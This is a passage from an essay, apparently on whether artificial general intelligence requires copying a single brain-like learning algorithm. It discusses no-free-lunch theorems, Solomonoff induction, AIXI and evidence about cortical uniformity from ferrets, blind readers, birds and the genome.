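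The even spread is also a very special condition. For the related task of searching for the input with the best output, Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods perform equally well on average exactly when every problem in the set is equally likely and shuffling a problem's outputs among its inputs always produces a problem in the set. The 16 two-bit rules can form 65,535 different non-empty sets, of which only 31 meet the shuffling condition. Igel and Toussaint add that the sets of problems people care about in practice are unlikely to meet it.

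Wolpert accepts that some problems are more likely than others in the real world, but he denies that this alone justifies any particular learner. How well a learner does depends on how closely its assumptions match the actual distribution of problems, and that distribution might suit a different learner better. A defender of a universal learner has to say what real problems have in common and show that the learner exploits it.

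Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose that real-world data tend to be simple, in the sense of having low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. At most one in 524,288 random strings has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself, so almost none can be compressed much. Goldblum and colleagues showed that trained neural networks can greatly compress real datasets.

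Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether neural networks are biased toward simple patterns even in data they were not designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. A convolutional network, which is designed for images, learned to classify these meaningless pictures well. The researchers then calculated an upper limit on its error on new data by adding a penalty to its training error. The penalty is smaller the more the trained network can be compressed. The limit was close to the actual error, which suggests that a general bias toward simplicity explained most of the network's success.

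Goldblum and colleagues also measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to number sequences produced by short arithmetic formulas. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer. GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so they ran a simpler version of the test on GPT-2 networks whose weights were still random. Those networks also favoured simple sequences, so at least part of the preference comes from the networks' design and how engineers set the starting weights.

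But what counts as simple depends on the language used to express the rules. If the basic operations are AND, OR and NOT, then OR takes one operation and XOR takes four, so a learner that prefers simple rules would choose OR in the example above. If the basic operations are AND and XOR, then XOR takes one operation and OR takes three, so the same learner would choose XOR. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises this objection and reports no known theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model with success on new data. The known guarantees rely on an assumption about which models are likely in the first place. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that theory can justify a learner relative to its assumptions but cannot justify the assumptions absolutely.

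*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts that every learner needs an inductive bias, but points out that animals and machines often do learn well. That fact is enough for a forecast about AGI, because an engineer only needs to build a learner that suits the patterns the world has, not prove that the world will go on having patterns. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not rule out a learner that is good at every problem people care about.

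### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that assumes only that some program generates the data. It considers every program whose output starts with the data seen so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The probability of a string x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Solomonoff induction predicts the probability that symbol a comes next after a sequence x by dividing P(xa) by P(x). If two programs both fit the data and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight.

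*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives a precise sense in which the method is optimal. A predictor's log loss is 0 bits if it was certain of what happened, 1 bit if it gave it a probability of one half, and more if it gave it a lower probability. A combination of many predictors that gives predictor i a starting weight w assigns any sequence at least w times the probability that predictor i assigns it. Taking logarithms shows that the combination's total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log₂ w bits, however long the sequence runs. A predictor that starts with a thousandth of the weight can therefore never get more than about ten bits ahead. Solomonoff's method includes every computable predictor, so none of them can beat it by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that predictor's starting weight.

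No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method of prediction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always outputting the bit that the predictor rates as less likely to come next. So a predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot be computable. Sterkenburg shows that Solomonoff's predictions cannot even be approximated steadily from below. A program can keep revising its estimate towards the right value, but nobody can be sure that the latest revision is better than the one before.

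Even this ideal is not unique, because program lengths depend on the programming language, so each choice of universal machine gives a different Solomonoff predictor. Any such machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the two measures of complexity differ by at most a constant. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on which machines are chosen. If writing the laws of physics in an awkward language takes a million extra bits, the guarantee allows a million extra bits of loss before the predictor catches up. Sterkenburg also notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

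### From prediction to action and search

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's prediction method to choosing actions. At each step it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. But in 2015 he and Jan Leike showed that every agent meets this standard if the range of environments is wide enough, so meeting it doesn't show that AIXI is better than other agents. They also showed that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the machine used to define program length. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can start out nearly certain that departing from some fixed routine will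 permanently end all reward, and so never test that belief.

AIXItl, the computable version, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It does at least as well as any agent within those limits that can prove its own estimates of future reward. Each decision takes roughly t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹.

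Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, is a method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs every possible program at once, giving each n-bit program 1/2ⁿ of the computing time, and checks each answer the programs produce. If some n-bit program solves the problem in a given time, universal search takes at most about 2ⁿ times as long. Because that factor stays the same as the problem grows, theorists call the method optimal up to a constant.

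The constant makes it useless in practice. If the best program were 100 bits long and took a millionth of a second, the guaranteed time would be about 40 million billion years, or roughly three million times the age of the universe. Useful programs are much longer. Goldblum and colleagues cite a vision model, close to the best of its time, that a programmer can write in 280 characters, which is remarkably short even with the help of a large software library. At eight bits a character, that is 2,240 bits, which gives a factor of about 10⁶⁷⁴. Hutter later designed an algorithm that cuts the multiplying factor to about five, but it must first search through mathematical proofs, which adds a fixed amount of time that is just as impractical.

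These theories treat constant factors as unimportant, but Byrnes and his opponents disagree about algorithms that are practical to run. A practical learner has to avoid nearly all of this search by starting with good guesses about where to look, and the optimality results don't establish how many different sets of guesses would be good enough.

### How short could a powerful learner be?

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a computable learner with power similar to Solomonoff induction cannot be short, even though Solomonoff induction itself can be defined in two lines. His proof adds one step to Putnam's. The program that generates the hostile sequence contains the predictor and an instruction to reverse its output, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence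 barely more complex than itself. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. To learn everything a million-bit program could generate, a predictor would have to be about a million bits long, even with unlimited time and data.

Legg extends the result to agents that learn from reward, since they must predict the consequences of their actions. He also proves that beyond some level of complexity, which he puts on the order of 1,000 bits, no fixed system of mathematics can prove that a particular predictor has this power. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

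The theorem still allows a short algorithm to learn a great deal, because it concerns only predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences designed to defeat them. For example, a program of a few lines can learn any repeating pattern, even one with a billion random digits in each repetition. Legg also describes a short predictor that eventually learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the sequence so far. After 100 symbols, the next prediction can take as many as 10⁶⁰ steps.

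So the sequences that require a complex predictor are ones no physical computer could generate for long. If the world contains only patterns that take fairly little computation, a short but extremely slow learner can learn them. Legg's argument still applies when computing time is limited, because a sequence that defeats a fast predictor takes little more time to generate than the predictor takes to run. Every practical learner therefore fails on some sequences that a practical computer could produce, and two learners may fail on different ones. The theorem does not address whether any of those sequences matter to a scientist or a company, which depends on what the world is like.

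### The master algorithm and the simple algorithm

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, proposed in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm* that a single learning algorithm could extract from data everything people know or will ever know. He divided machine learning into five schools. Symbolists run deduction backwards to find rules, connectionists adjust networks by backpropagation, evolutionaries breed programs, Bayesians update probabilities, and analogisers reason from similar cases. Each school has a method that could in principle learn anything from enough data, though the amount needed may be infinite. Domingos expected the master algorithm to combine the strengths of all five.

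He argued that the cortex appears to use much the same mechanism throughout, that evolution is a simple procedure which produced every living thing, and that a few learning methods already work in unrelated fields. He knew the theoretical obstacles well, having criticised attempts to justify Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, in the late 1990s, partly on no-free-lunch grounds. He answered that learning does require assumptions, but that very general ones, such as that similar cases have similar outcomes, help a great deal in the real world.

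Domingos's hypothesis is that such an algorithm exists, while the Unique Solution view requires it to be the only practical one. His own examples are evidence against uniqueness, because if evolution and the cortex are both universal learners, there are at least two, and they work quite differently. Byrnes could fairly reply that evolution is far too slow to count as practical, but an algorithm that combined five schools still might not look much like a brain.

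Michael Nielsen's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks, begins its case for simplicity with the history of science. The movements of planets and comets looked hopelessly varied until Newton explained them with one law. Nielsen then estimates how much information the brain's design could contain. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions, each carrying two bits. If half the difference concerns the brain, the distinctively human part of the design takes 125 million bits, as much as 25 million words of English or 30 copies of the King James Bible. A crude description of every connection in an adult brain would take about half a billion times more. The genes must therefore specify general principles, and development and learning must supply the details.

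Nielsen also cites an experiment from 2000 in which neuroscientists rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed some of the organisation of visual cortex, and the ferrets could respond to lights, though the tests covered only very rough aspects of vision.

As evidence against a simple algorithm, Nielsen cites behaviours that appear in every human culture, such as music and some features of grammar, and the fact that particular functions occupy similar places in everyone's brain. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, concluded from such evidence that intelligence comes from a "society" of many different simple processes, with no single principle behind it. Nielsen finds this unconvincing because different regions could still develop from common principles. He favours a simple algorithm, mainly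 because optimists try more things, but he doubts that anyone will ever write an artificial intelligence in a thousand lines of code.

The genetic estimate sets a useful but loose limit. It leaves out everything humans share with chimpanzees, and the whole human genome holds about 6 billion bits, 48 times the estimated 125 million. Even 125 million bits could hold a compact learning algorithm plus a very large number of specialised parts. And if the learning algorithm is short, it need not be the only short one that does the job. Merge sort and quicksort, for example, both sort lists, and each fits on half a page.

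### Richards and Byrnes on general intelligence

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, doubts that "general intelligence" is a coherent target. In a 2022 interview with Michaël Trazzi, he started with the no-free-lunch theorem but agreed that the set of all possible tasks includes bizarre ones nobody needs an AI to do. His main argument was that useful tasks such as folding proteins, directing traffic and manufacturing new materials seem to need quite separate kinds of expertise, so he expected specialised systems to keep beating general ones. He cited Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many different tasks, which he said benefited more from training within a domain than from training on everything. He gave his reasons for not believing in AGI again on the SuperDataScience podcast, in *Universal principles of intelligence across humans and machines with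 Prof Blake Richards* (2023).

Byrnes agreed that the three jobs have little in common, but replied that working out how to do a job is a different skill from doing it, and that this skill does carry over. He suggested that the mathematician John von Neumann might have built a protein-folding program, a robot traffic guard and a chemical factory if he had been given the relevant literature, a laboratory, money to hire people and 30 years for each project. Similarly, an AGI that could not fold proteins would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, or invent something like it. Byrnes would count an AI as an AGI if it called on a team of specialised AIs and built new ones when it needed them.

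Byrnes has the stronger argument about the word "general". The ability to create specialised programs is still general even if those programs outperform people at every one of these jobs, and human engineers already have some of that ability. But his reply does not show that the ability comes from one learning algorithm. Minsky's society of different processes could also read papers, hire technicians and build factories. Richards's point about specialisation may apply here too, because finding a good hypothesis, planning a long project and judging whom to trust could each need a different method. The first premise of the case for brain-like AGI is that "figuring things out" is one problem. Byrnes and Richards disagree about that premise, and the no-free-lunch theorem offers little support for either position.

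### One bias and many ways to compute it

If real problems do share enough structure, a single inductive bias could serve nearly all of them. More than one algorithm might still implement that bias, since different procedures can arrive at the same predictions, just as many different fast Fourier transforms produce the same output. In the two-bit example, one learner could list rules in order of length and stop at the first that fits. Another could adjust the weights of a small network while penalising complicated solutions. Both could arrive at OR using very different amounts of computation.

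The work on simplicity contains several such routes. Goldblum and colleagues found a preference for simple patterns in both convolutional networks and transformers, which have quite different layouts. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, a routine practice in training, already amounts to a strong preference for functions with short programs. The paper also describes a separate proposal that builds such a preference into transformers by assigning probabilities to their weights according to the complexity of what they compute.

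A learner also doesn't have to match the ideal exactly. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied predictors that come close to Solomonoff's. The extra error, averaged over environments weighted by their prior probability, is at most proportional to the size of the mismatch. But in an environment with low prior probability, the approximation can do substantially worse. Two learners that are practical to run could therefore be about equally good in ordinary circumstances and fail in different unusual ones.

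A supporter of the Unique Solution view can answer that practical learners differ in quality, and that few may be good enough for AGI. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that transformers use a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many simple procedures that would generalise well. Perhaps the brain has the only practical method that avoids every such weakness. Proving this would require showing that every other kind of algorithm needs too much data or computation to reach human-level competence in the real world. No existing theorem is close to proving this, and none shows that a good alternative exists either.

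## Whether the brain runs one learning algorithm, and whether it can be copied

Byrnes and Cannell think that the human brain acquires most of its knowledge with one compact learning method, and that engineers could find this method without understanding the rest of the brain. Much of the evidence concerns the neocortex, the folded sheet of tissue a few millimetres thick that covers the brain and handles most perception, language and planning.

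### Mountcastle's hypothesis

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, lowered electrodes into the region of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Cells directly above and below one another tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body, while cells a fraction of a millimetre to the side might respond to something else. He called each vertical group a column. In 1978 he proposed that the whole neocortex repeats this basic unit and that every region performs the same operation. On this view, one region handles vision and another controls movement only because they have different connections to the eyes, the muscles and the rest of the brain. His main evidence was that nearly all regions have similar layers and cell types, and the differences can be so slight that anatomists disagree about them.

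Jeff Hawkins, who runs the neocortex research company Numenta, brought the idea to AI researchers in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. According to Byrnes's *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, Hawkins claims that every part of the neocortex runs the same algorithm. If so, a researcher who understood one patch of cortex would understand most of the rest. Hawkins doesn't think the regions are identical, and neither did Mountcastle. The dispute is over how much the regions have in common.

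Even the number of repeating units is unsettled. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes gives 2 million columns or 200 million "minicolumns", depending on whom you ask, while Hawkins's 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* gives about 150,000 columns. The minicolumn figure is the largest because a minicolumn is a thread of only about a hundred neurons. The gap between 150,000 and 2 million columns suggests that people who believe in a repeating unit disagree about what it is.

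Cell counts also suggest that the cortex is fairly uniform by the standards of other organs, but less uniform than Mountcastle's followers first thought. In 1980 Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted the neurons in a narrow strip running from the surface of the cortex to its base, in several regions of several mammals. They found about 110 almost everywhere, but about 270 in the primary visual cortex of primates. Later researchers, using a different method, found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varied about threefold between primate species.

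### Ferrets, blind readers and missing hemispheres

If the tissue is the same everywhere, a region that receives different signals should learn a different job. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this in ferrets, in research that Nielsen cites. A ferret's brain is so immature at birth that fibres from the eyes are still growing towards their targets. The researchers removed some of those targets and cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, and it passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

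In one of two papers published in 2000, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur examined the auditory cortex of these ferrets. Many of its cells now responded best to lines at a particular angle, about as selectively as cells in normal visual cortex. Cells with similar preferences lay close together, but the map they formed was less orderly than a normal one. The sideways connections between cells were patchier than in normal auditory cortex but less patchy than in visual cortex.

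In the other paper, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested how the ferrets used the signals. They rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the animals to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light. During training, only the normal side could detect the lights. When a light later appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets treated it as a light. They could also distinguish striped patterns through the rewired pathway, but with less acuity than normal.

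Cannell treats the ferret study as important evidence for a single cortical algorithm, and suggests that crude surgery might explain the weaker vision. That is possible, but his conclusion is broader than the experiment. Hearing and vision both involve finding patterns in signals from a sense organ, so it would have been more surprising if the rewired tissue had learned to plan a route. The mixed pattern of connections could also mean that some of the original auditory design survived.

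Another possibility is that each region carries several innate programs and switches on the one that suits its input, much as a stem cell can become muscle or nerve. Skills that evolution could not have prepared for count against this explanation. Blind people who read Braille use their primary visual cortex to do it. In the 1990s researchers found that briefly disrupting that region with magnetic pulses made them misread letters, and doctors later reported that a blind woman lost her ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged the region on both sides. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* adds studies of people who learned to interpret signals delivered to the tongue, and of blind people who navigate by clicking and listening for echoes. In the 2011 echo study, Thaler and colleagues found that two expert echolocators processed the echoes largely in visual cortex.

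Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that neuroscientists have over-interpreted these findings, including the ferret experiments. They think injury or blindness mostly strengthens abilities a region already had, because visual cortex receives some touch and sound signals in sighted people too. A region that analyses shapes might do so whether a person sees or feels them. This would explain why the visual cortex of blind people responds to Braille and perhaps to echoes. It is harder to explain in this way reports that the visual cortex of people blind from birth responds to the grammar of spoken sentences, unless that region has some hidden aptitude for language.

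Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. One man lost his left hemisphere, which usually handles language, at age five, yet he graduated from college and had above-average intelligence. His right hemisphere must have learned a great deal that it normally would not. But that hemisphere was nearly a mirror image of the one he lost, with counterparts to its language areas, so the case is weaker evidence that any patch of cortex can replace any other.

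### Bird brains

Birds have no six-layered neocortex, yet crows make tools and some parrots learn to use words. The corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, looks mostly like a collection of clumps. In 2020 Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to trace nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls. In the sensory areas they found repeating columns crossed by horizontal fibres, rather like those of mammals. In the comments on *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes goes further, saying that a bundle of cells in a bird's or lizard's pallium does a similar calculation to a human cortical column.

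Birds and mammals may have inherited these similar circuits from their common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago, or they may have evolved them separately. In 2025 Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how the sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The neurons of comparable circuits formed at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain, which suggested to the researchers that the circuits had evolved separately. If they are right, birds provide some evidence for the second premise, that practical solutions are few. The evidence is weaker because both lineages started with a simpler pallium and a thalamus inherited from that ancestor. Bird circuits also work without the cortex's six layers, which makes it harder to know which features of the cortex an engineer would need.

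### What the genome can hold

Like Nielsen, Byrnes argues that the human genome is too small to describe the brain's detailed wiring. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), he uses the cerebellum as an example. This part of the brain, at the back of the head, has about 50 billion neurons called granule cells. Even one yes-or-no instruction per cell would take about eight times as many bits as the whole genome holds.

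Byrnes thinks granule cells combine nearby signals more or less at random, which gives the next stage many different mixtures to work with. Similarly, a restaurant chain predicting the sales of a new branch could give its model random combinations of unemployment rates, local prices and other data along with the originals, without knowing in advance which combinations would be useful. If the brain does this, the cells that receive the mixtures must learn how to use them. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a comparable structure, which supports the idea. Parts of the neocortex also have granule cells, but the motor cortex largely lacks the layer that contains them, so he needs other evidence there.

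Cannell makes a slightly different argument from the genome. He says genes can specify every connection in a brain with a thousand neurons, but a much larger brain has to come from rules for copying modules. He adds that extra genetic code uses energy whenever a cell divides. The amount can't be very great, since an onion cell has about five times as much DNA as a human cell.

Neither argument shows that all the modules learn in the same way. In 2016 Glasser and colleagues divided each side of the human cortex into 180 distinguishable areas. Giving each area its own 100,000-bit learning algorithm would take up only about 0.3% of the genome. Byrnes accepts this point and says that 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in different parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch, though he doesn't think there are that many.

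### Evolved modules

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, described the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". They meant separate programs for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators, each of which evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced. Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus are well-known defenders of similar views. They accept that people learn, but think that much of this learning consists of supplying information to innate programs that evolved for particular subjects.

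The strongest anatomical evidence for this view, which Nielsen also considered, is that functions are found in consistent places in the brain. Cannell acknowledges that this seems to favour evolved modules, but reading shows why it might not. Literate adults have a small area, usually on the lower left side of the brain, that responds strongly to written words. It is in much the same place in readers of Chinese and English, although writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors were illiterate until recently. Evolution could not have built a reading module in that time, so something else must explain the consistent location, such as the area's connections to vision and language.

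Face recognition is a better candidate for an innate module, because faces have mattered throughout primate history. In 2017 Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective areas, though they did develop areas for other things they had seen, which suggests that face areas depend on learning. But in 2020 Ratan Murty and colleagues found that in people blind from birth, the usual face area responded more to touching 3D-printed faces than to touching other objects. The region might inherit connections that suit it to faces and still need some kind of experience before it can process them. If so, evolution influences what each region learns but does not supply the complete ability.

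Visible differences between regions can also be interpreted in more than one way. Some parts of the cortex have three layers, most have six, and the visual cortex of primates can have more. Byrnes compares these differences to hyperparameters, the settings (such as how fast a network learns) that an engineer chooses before training. He notes that the transition from three-layered to six-layered cortex is gradual. A neural network can gain or lose layers and still learn, whereas a program that sorts lists can't change by small steps into one that solves logical puzzles while remaining useful at every step.

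This is a good argument against neighbouring regions running completely unrelated algorithms, but they could still run related ones that differ in important ways. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at MIT, compared the cortex to hands and feet, which develop under related genetic programs but are meaningfully different. An engineer who understood only feet would know a good deal about hands but might still fail to build one that could hold a pen.

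New maps of cell types support a division between the cortex and older parts of the brain more clearly than they support uniformity within the cortex. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases of the whole mouse brain that classify millions of cells by their active genes. The atlases show that different parts of the cortex, like those of the striatum and cerebellum, mostly repeat the same cell types with modest local changes. Neuroscientists had once thought that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types of neuron, because it supports the most complex thinking. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, where small neighbouring clusters have their own specialised types.

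Chen and Macosko conclude that the cortex grows by making more copies of a general-purpose design, while the deep regions grow by adding new kinds of cell for particular jobs. Their review has not been peer-reviewed, and they interpret the atlases using Byrnes's vocabulary, so it is not a wholly independent confirmation of his theory. Shared cell types also don't guarantee a shared algorithm, since an engineer can build a radio and a calculator from the same transistors. Even so, the atlases could easily have shown a different set of cells in every cortical area, which would have been a serious problem for the uniformity hypothesis.

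### Learning rules and computations

In 2014 Marcus, Marblestone and the computer scientist Tom Dean challenged cortical uniformity in an essay in *Science*. In their *Frequently Asked Questions* about the essay, they pointed out that after forty years neuroscientists still didn't agree on what the supposed single computation was. They suggested that the cortex might instead use a diverse set of computations. Their ten candidates included working memory, controlling where information flows, and variable binding, which means temporarily attaching a particular value to a general role, as when a listener works out who is the subject of a sentence.

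Byrnes later argued that one algorithm could account for all ten items on the list. He sketched how a system that builds and combines predictive models might do each job, though for several he admitted that he hadn't looked into the details. He now warns readers that he wrote the piece early in his study of neuroscience and that it contains mistakes. The piece shows that the list doesn't refute uniformity, but it offers only sketches, not a working program.

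Marblestone explained in 2016, in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*, why the two sides might be talking about different things. He distinguished between a common computation, a common learning rule and a common communication interface. If the cortex has a common computation, every area processes its input in the same way from moment to moment. If it has only a common learning rule, experience changes the connections in the same way everywhere, but the resulting circuits can do very different things. If it has only a common interface, the areas exchange signals in a standard format but may otherwise work and learn quite differently. He considered the common interface the most plausible of the three and the common computation the least.

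Engineers can use backpropagation to train one artificial neural network to recognise photographs and another to play Go. The same rule adjusts both, but the finished networks perform different computations. The ten items that Marcus and his co-authors listed could likewise be results of one learning rule. Marblestone made the same point about his own table, and thought a better question would have been how many kinds of learning rule there are.

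The learning rule matters more than the computations for the Unique Solution view, because Byrnes's claim is about learning algorithms, not the models they produce. At the time, Marblestone was working on a theory in which the brain had at least one very powerful learning rule, roughly equivalent to backpropagation, and trained different areas toward different goals. But he thought the "small number" of basic processes behind intelligence might turn out to be 20. He would still call 20 or 30 small, since researchers could hope to understand them all. A system with 20 essential parts is harder to describe as a single natural solution.

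Cannell draws a stronger conclusion from artificial networks. Many different learning algorithms, when trained on natural images or sounds, develop features like those in the corresponding part of the cortex. He calls this "a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis". It does show that a general learner could produce those features, which makes such a learner more plausible and is evidence against innate modules. But it also makes a unique learner less plausible, because the cortex could be using any of these algorithms, or different ones in different places, and we can't tell which from the features alone.

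### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes starts from the universal learner for some parts of the brain and from evolved modules for others. He proposes that the cortex, the striatum (a deeper structure involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones and improve only through learning within its lifetime. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10%. The genome still supplies their learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings, so they are not blank slates.

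The hypothalamus and brainstem, which with some smaller structures make up the remaining tenth or less, are useful from birth. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares their circuits to tax software, which needs a separate rule for every requirement in every state. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that responds to a dark shape expanding overhead and makes them run, since such a shape is often a bird of prey. The mouse's visual cortex may also learn to recognise birds, but the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will do so. The brainstem therefore needs its own crude detector, which explains why the brain processes vision in two places.

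Innate circuits also send the learning system rewards and other training signals, partly through dopamine. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason a squirrel learns to store nuts and a person learns to seek colleagues' approval, even though their learning algorithms are broadly similar. Marblestone, who had argued against uniformity in 2014, later presented this division between innate circuits and a learning system sympathetically in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

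Studies of newborns could test the theory, but they are hard to interpret. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains it gradually over the first year and beyond, which is what Byrnes would expect. Other researchers have reported that newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and music. By three months, a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, so the abilities it shows then may not be innate.

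Learning can start before an animal uses its senses. In animals that have never opened their eyes, cells in the visual cortex already respond most strongly to lines at particular angles. Defenders of innate circuits can cite this as evidence against learning from scratch. However, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and blocking them disrupts the development of the visual cortex. Byrnes can treat the waves as early training data. That answer may be right, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because almost any ability present at birth could have been learned in the womb.

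Cannell's universal learning machine is a purer version of the same idea. He argues that people learn all significant mental algorithms, and that the only innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. Some of those circuits are crude detectors that help the brain connect learned concepts to innate reactions. For instance, a simple detector for human shapes tends to fire at the same time as the learned concept of a person, so the brain can link the two. Byrnes accepts the general idea.

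They disagree more about motivation. Cannell thinks infants are driven mainly by curiosity and by a general tendency to keep their options open, which he calls empowerment. He says a child learns to seek status because other people's opinions strongly affect what it can do. He makes an exception for drives related to sex. Byrnes thinks an infant can't calculate what will give it more options later, so evolution had to supply many specific drives that usually have that effect, such as fear of heights and a desire for status.

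Byrnes and Cannell argued about why people like pictures of landscapes with water and trees. Byrnes suspected a simple innate visual preference that once guided people to good habitats, while Cannell thought such views are attractive because they offer information. Neither could derive a clear prediction about what people would hang on their walls, so the argument made little progress.

The number of innate drives that human intelligence depends on affects how much of the brain an engineer would have to copy. Byrnes expects an AGI to need some kind of curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a built-in tendency to pay attention to human speech and activity. Without that tendency, it might spend its time looking for ever deeper patterns in clouds. He thinks companies could leave out hunger, fear of spiders and most social instincts. If human intelligence depends on more innate drives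 than he supposes, a copy of the cortex alone would learn the wrong things, even if it learned them well.

### A simple function in a complicated circuit

Many neuroscientists expect that understanding the human brain will take centuries. Byrnes agrees with them about a full understanding, but denies that AGI requires one. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he likens understanding the brain well enough to build AGI to knowing how to train an artificial neural network. An engineer can write a short program that trains a network without knowing what each of its millions of connections will end up doing.

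He also argues that a circuit can do something simple in a very complicated way. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. He started with random configurations, kept those that were best at telling a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, varied them, and repeated this thousands of times. The final circuit needed only 37 logic gates and had no clock. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips and seemed to depend on electrical effects that the chip's designers never intended to be used. Thompson did not try to explain fully how it worked.

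Replacing the circuit would be easy, however. In a hundredth of a second, the lower tone completes 10 cycles and the higher one completes 100, so a program could count the cycles and check for more than 50. The programmer would need to know what the circuit was for, but nothing about its strange electrical behaviour.

Byrnes's biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a group of about 30 neurons that controls the rhythmic movements of the stomach. Eve Marder and other researchers have studied it for decades and know how its neurons connect. But according to *The Idea of the Brain*, a history Byrnes quotes without having checked its references, they still can't fully explain how it works. Byrnes replies that anyone who needs a rhythmic signal can produce one with a single line of code.

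Research on the ganglion gives this argument some support. In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, each with a different combination of connection strengths and electrical properties. More than 450,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range the researchers had measured in real lobsters. An engineer could therefore reproduce the rhythm without copying the exact settings of any particular animal.

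But the ganglion does more than produce a rhythm. It keeps working as the water temperature changes, and dozens of chemical signals can alter its pattern to suit different conditions. One line of code that generated the rhythm would do neither. Anyone copying a circuit must decide which parts of its behaviour matter, which is easy here only because the stomach muscles make the ganglion's main function obvious. A patch of cortex mostly sends signals to other parts of the brain, so researchers have no equivalent way to see what it contributes.

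Byrnes acknowledges that some useful functions may have no simple description. A brainstem reflex might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499 others, and evolution would keep it even if there were no simple explanation of what it computes. He thinks the cortex is different because its one overall job is to learn to predict events and choose rewarding actions. People have also used it to invent quantum mechanics, which no ancestral environment could have prepared them for. He infers that its learning algorithm must rely on very general regularities in the world.

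The inference is reasonable if the cortex learns from scratch. If Marcus or Pinker is right, the cortex also contains many specialised solutions to old problems, and some of those may be as hard to describe as the brainstem's. The argument about function therefore can't support the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because that claim is one of its premises.

### Fifty years without a working theory

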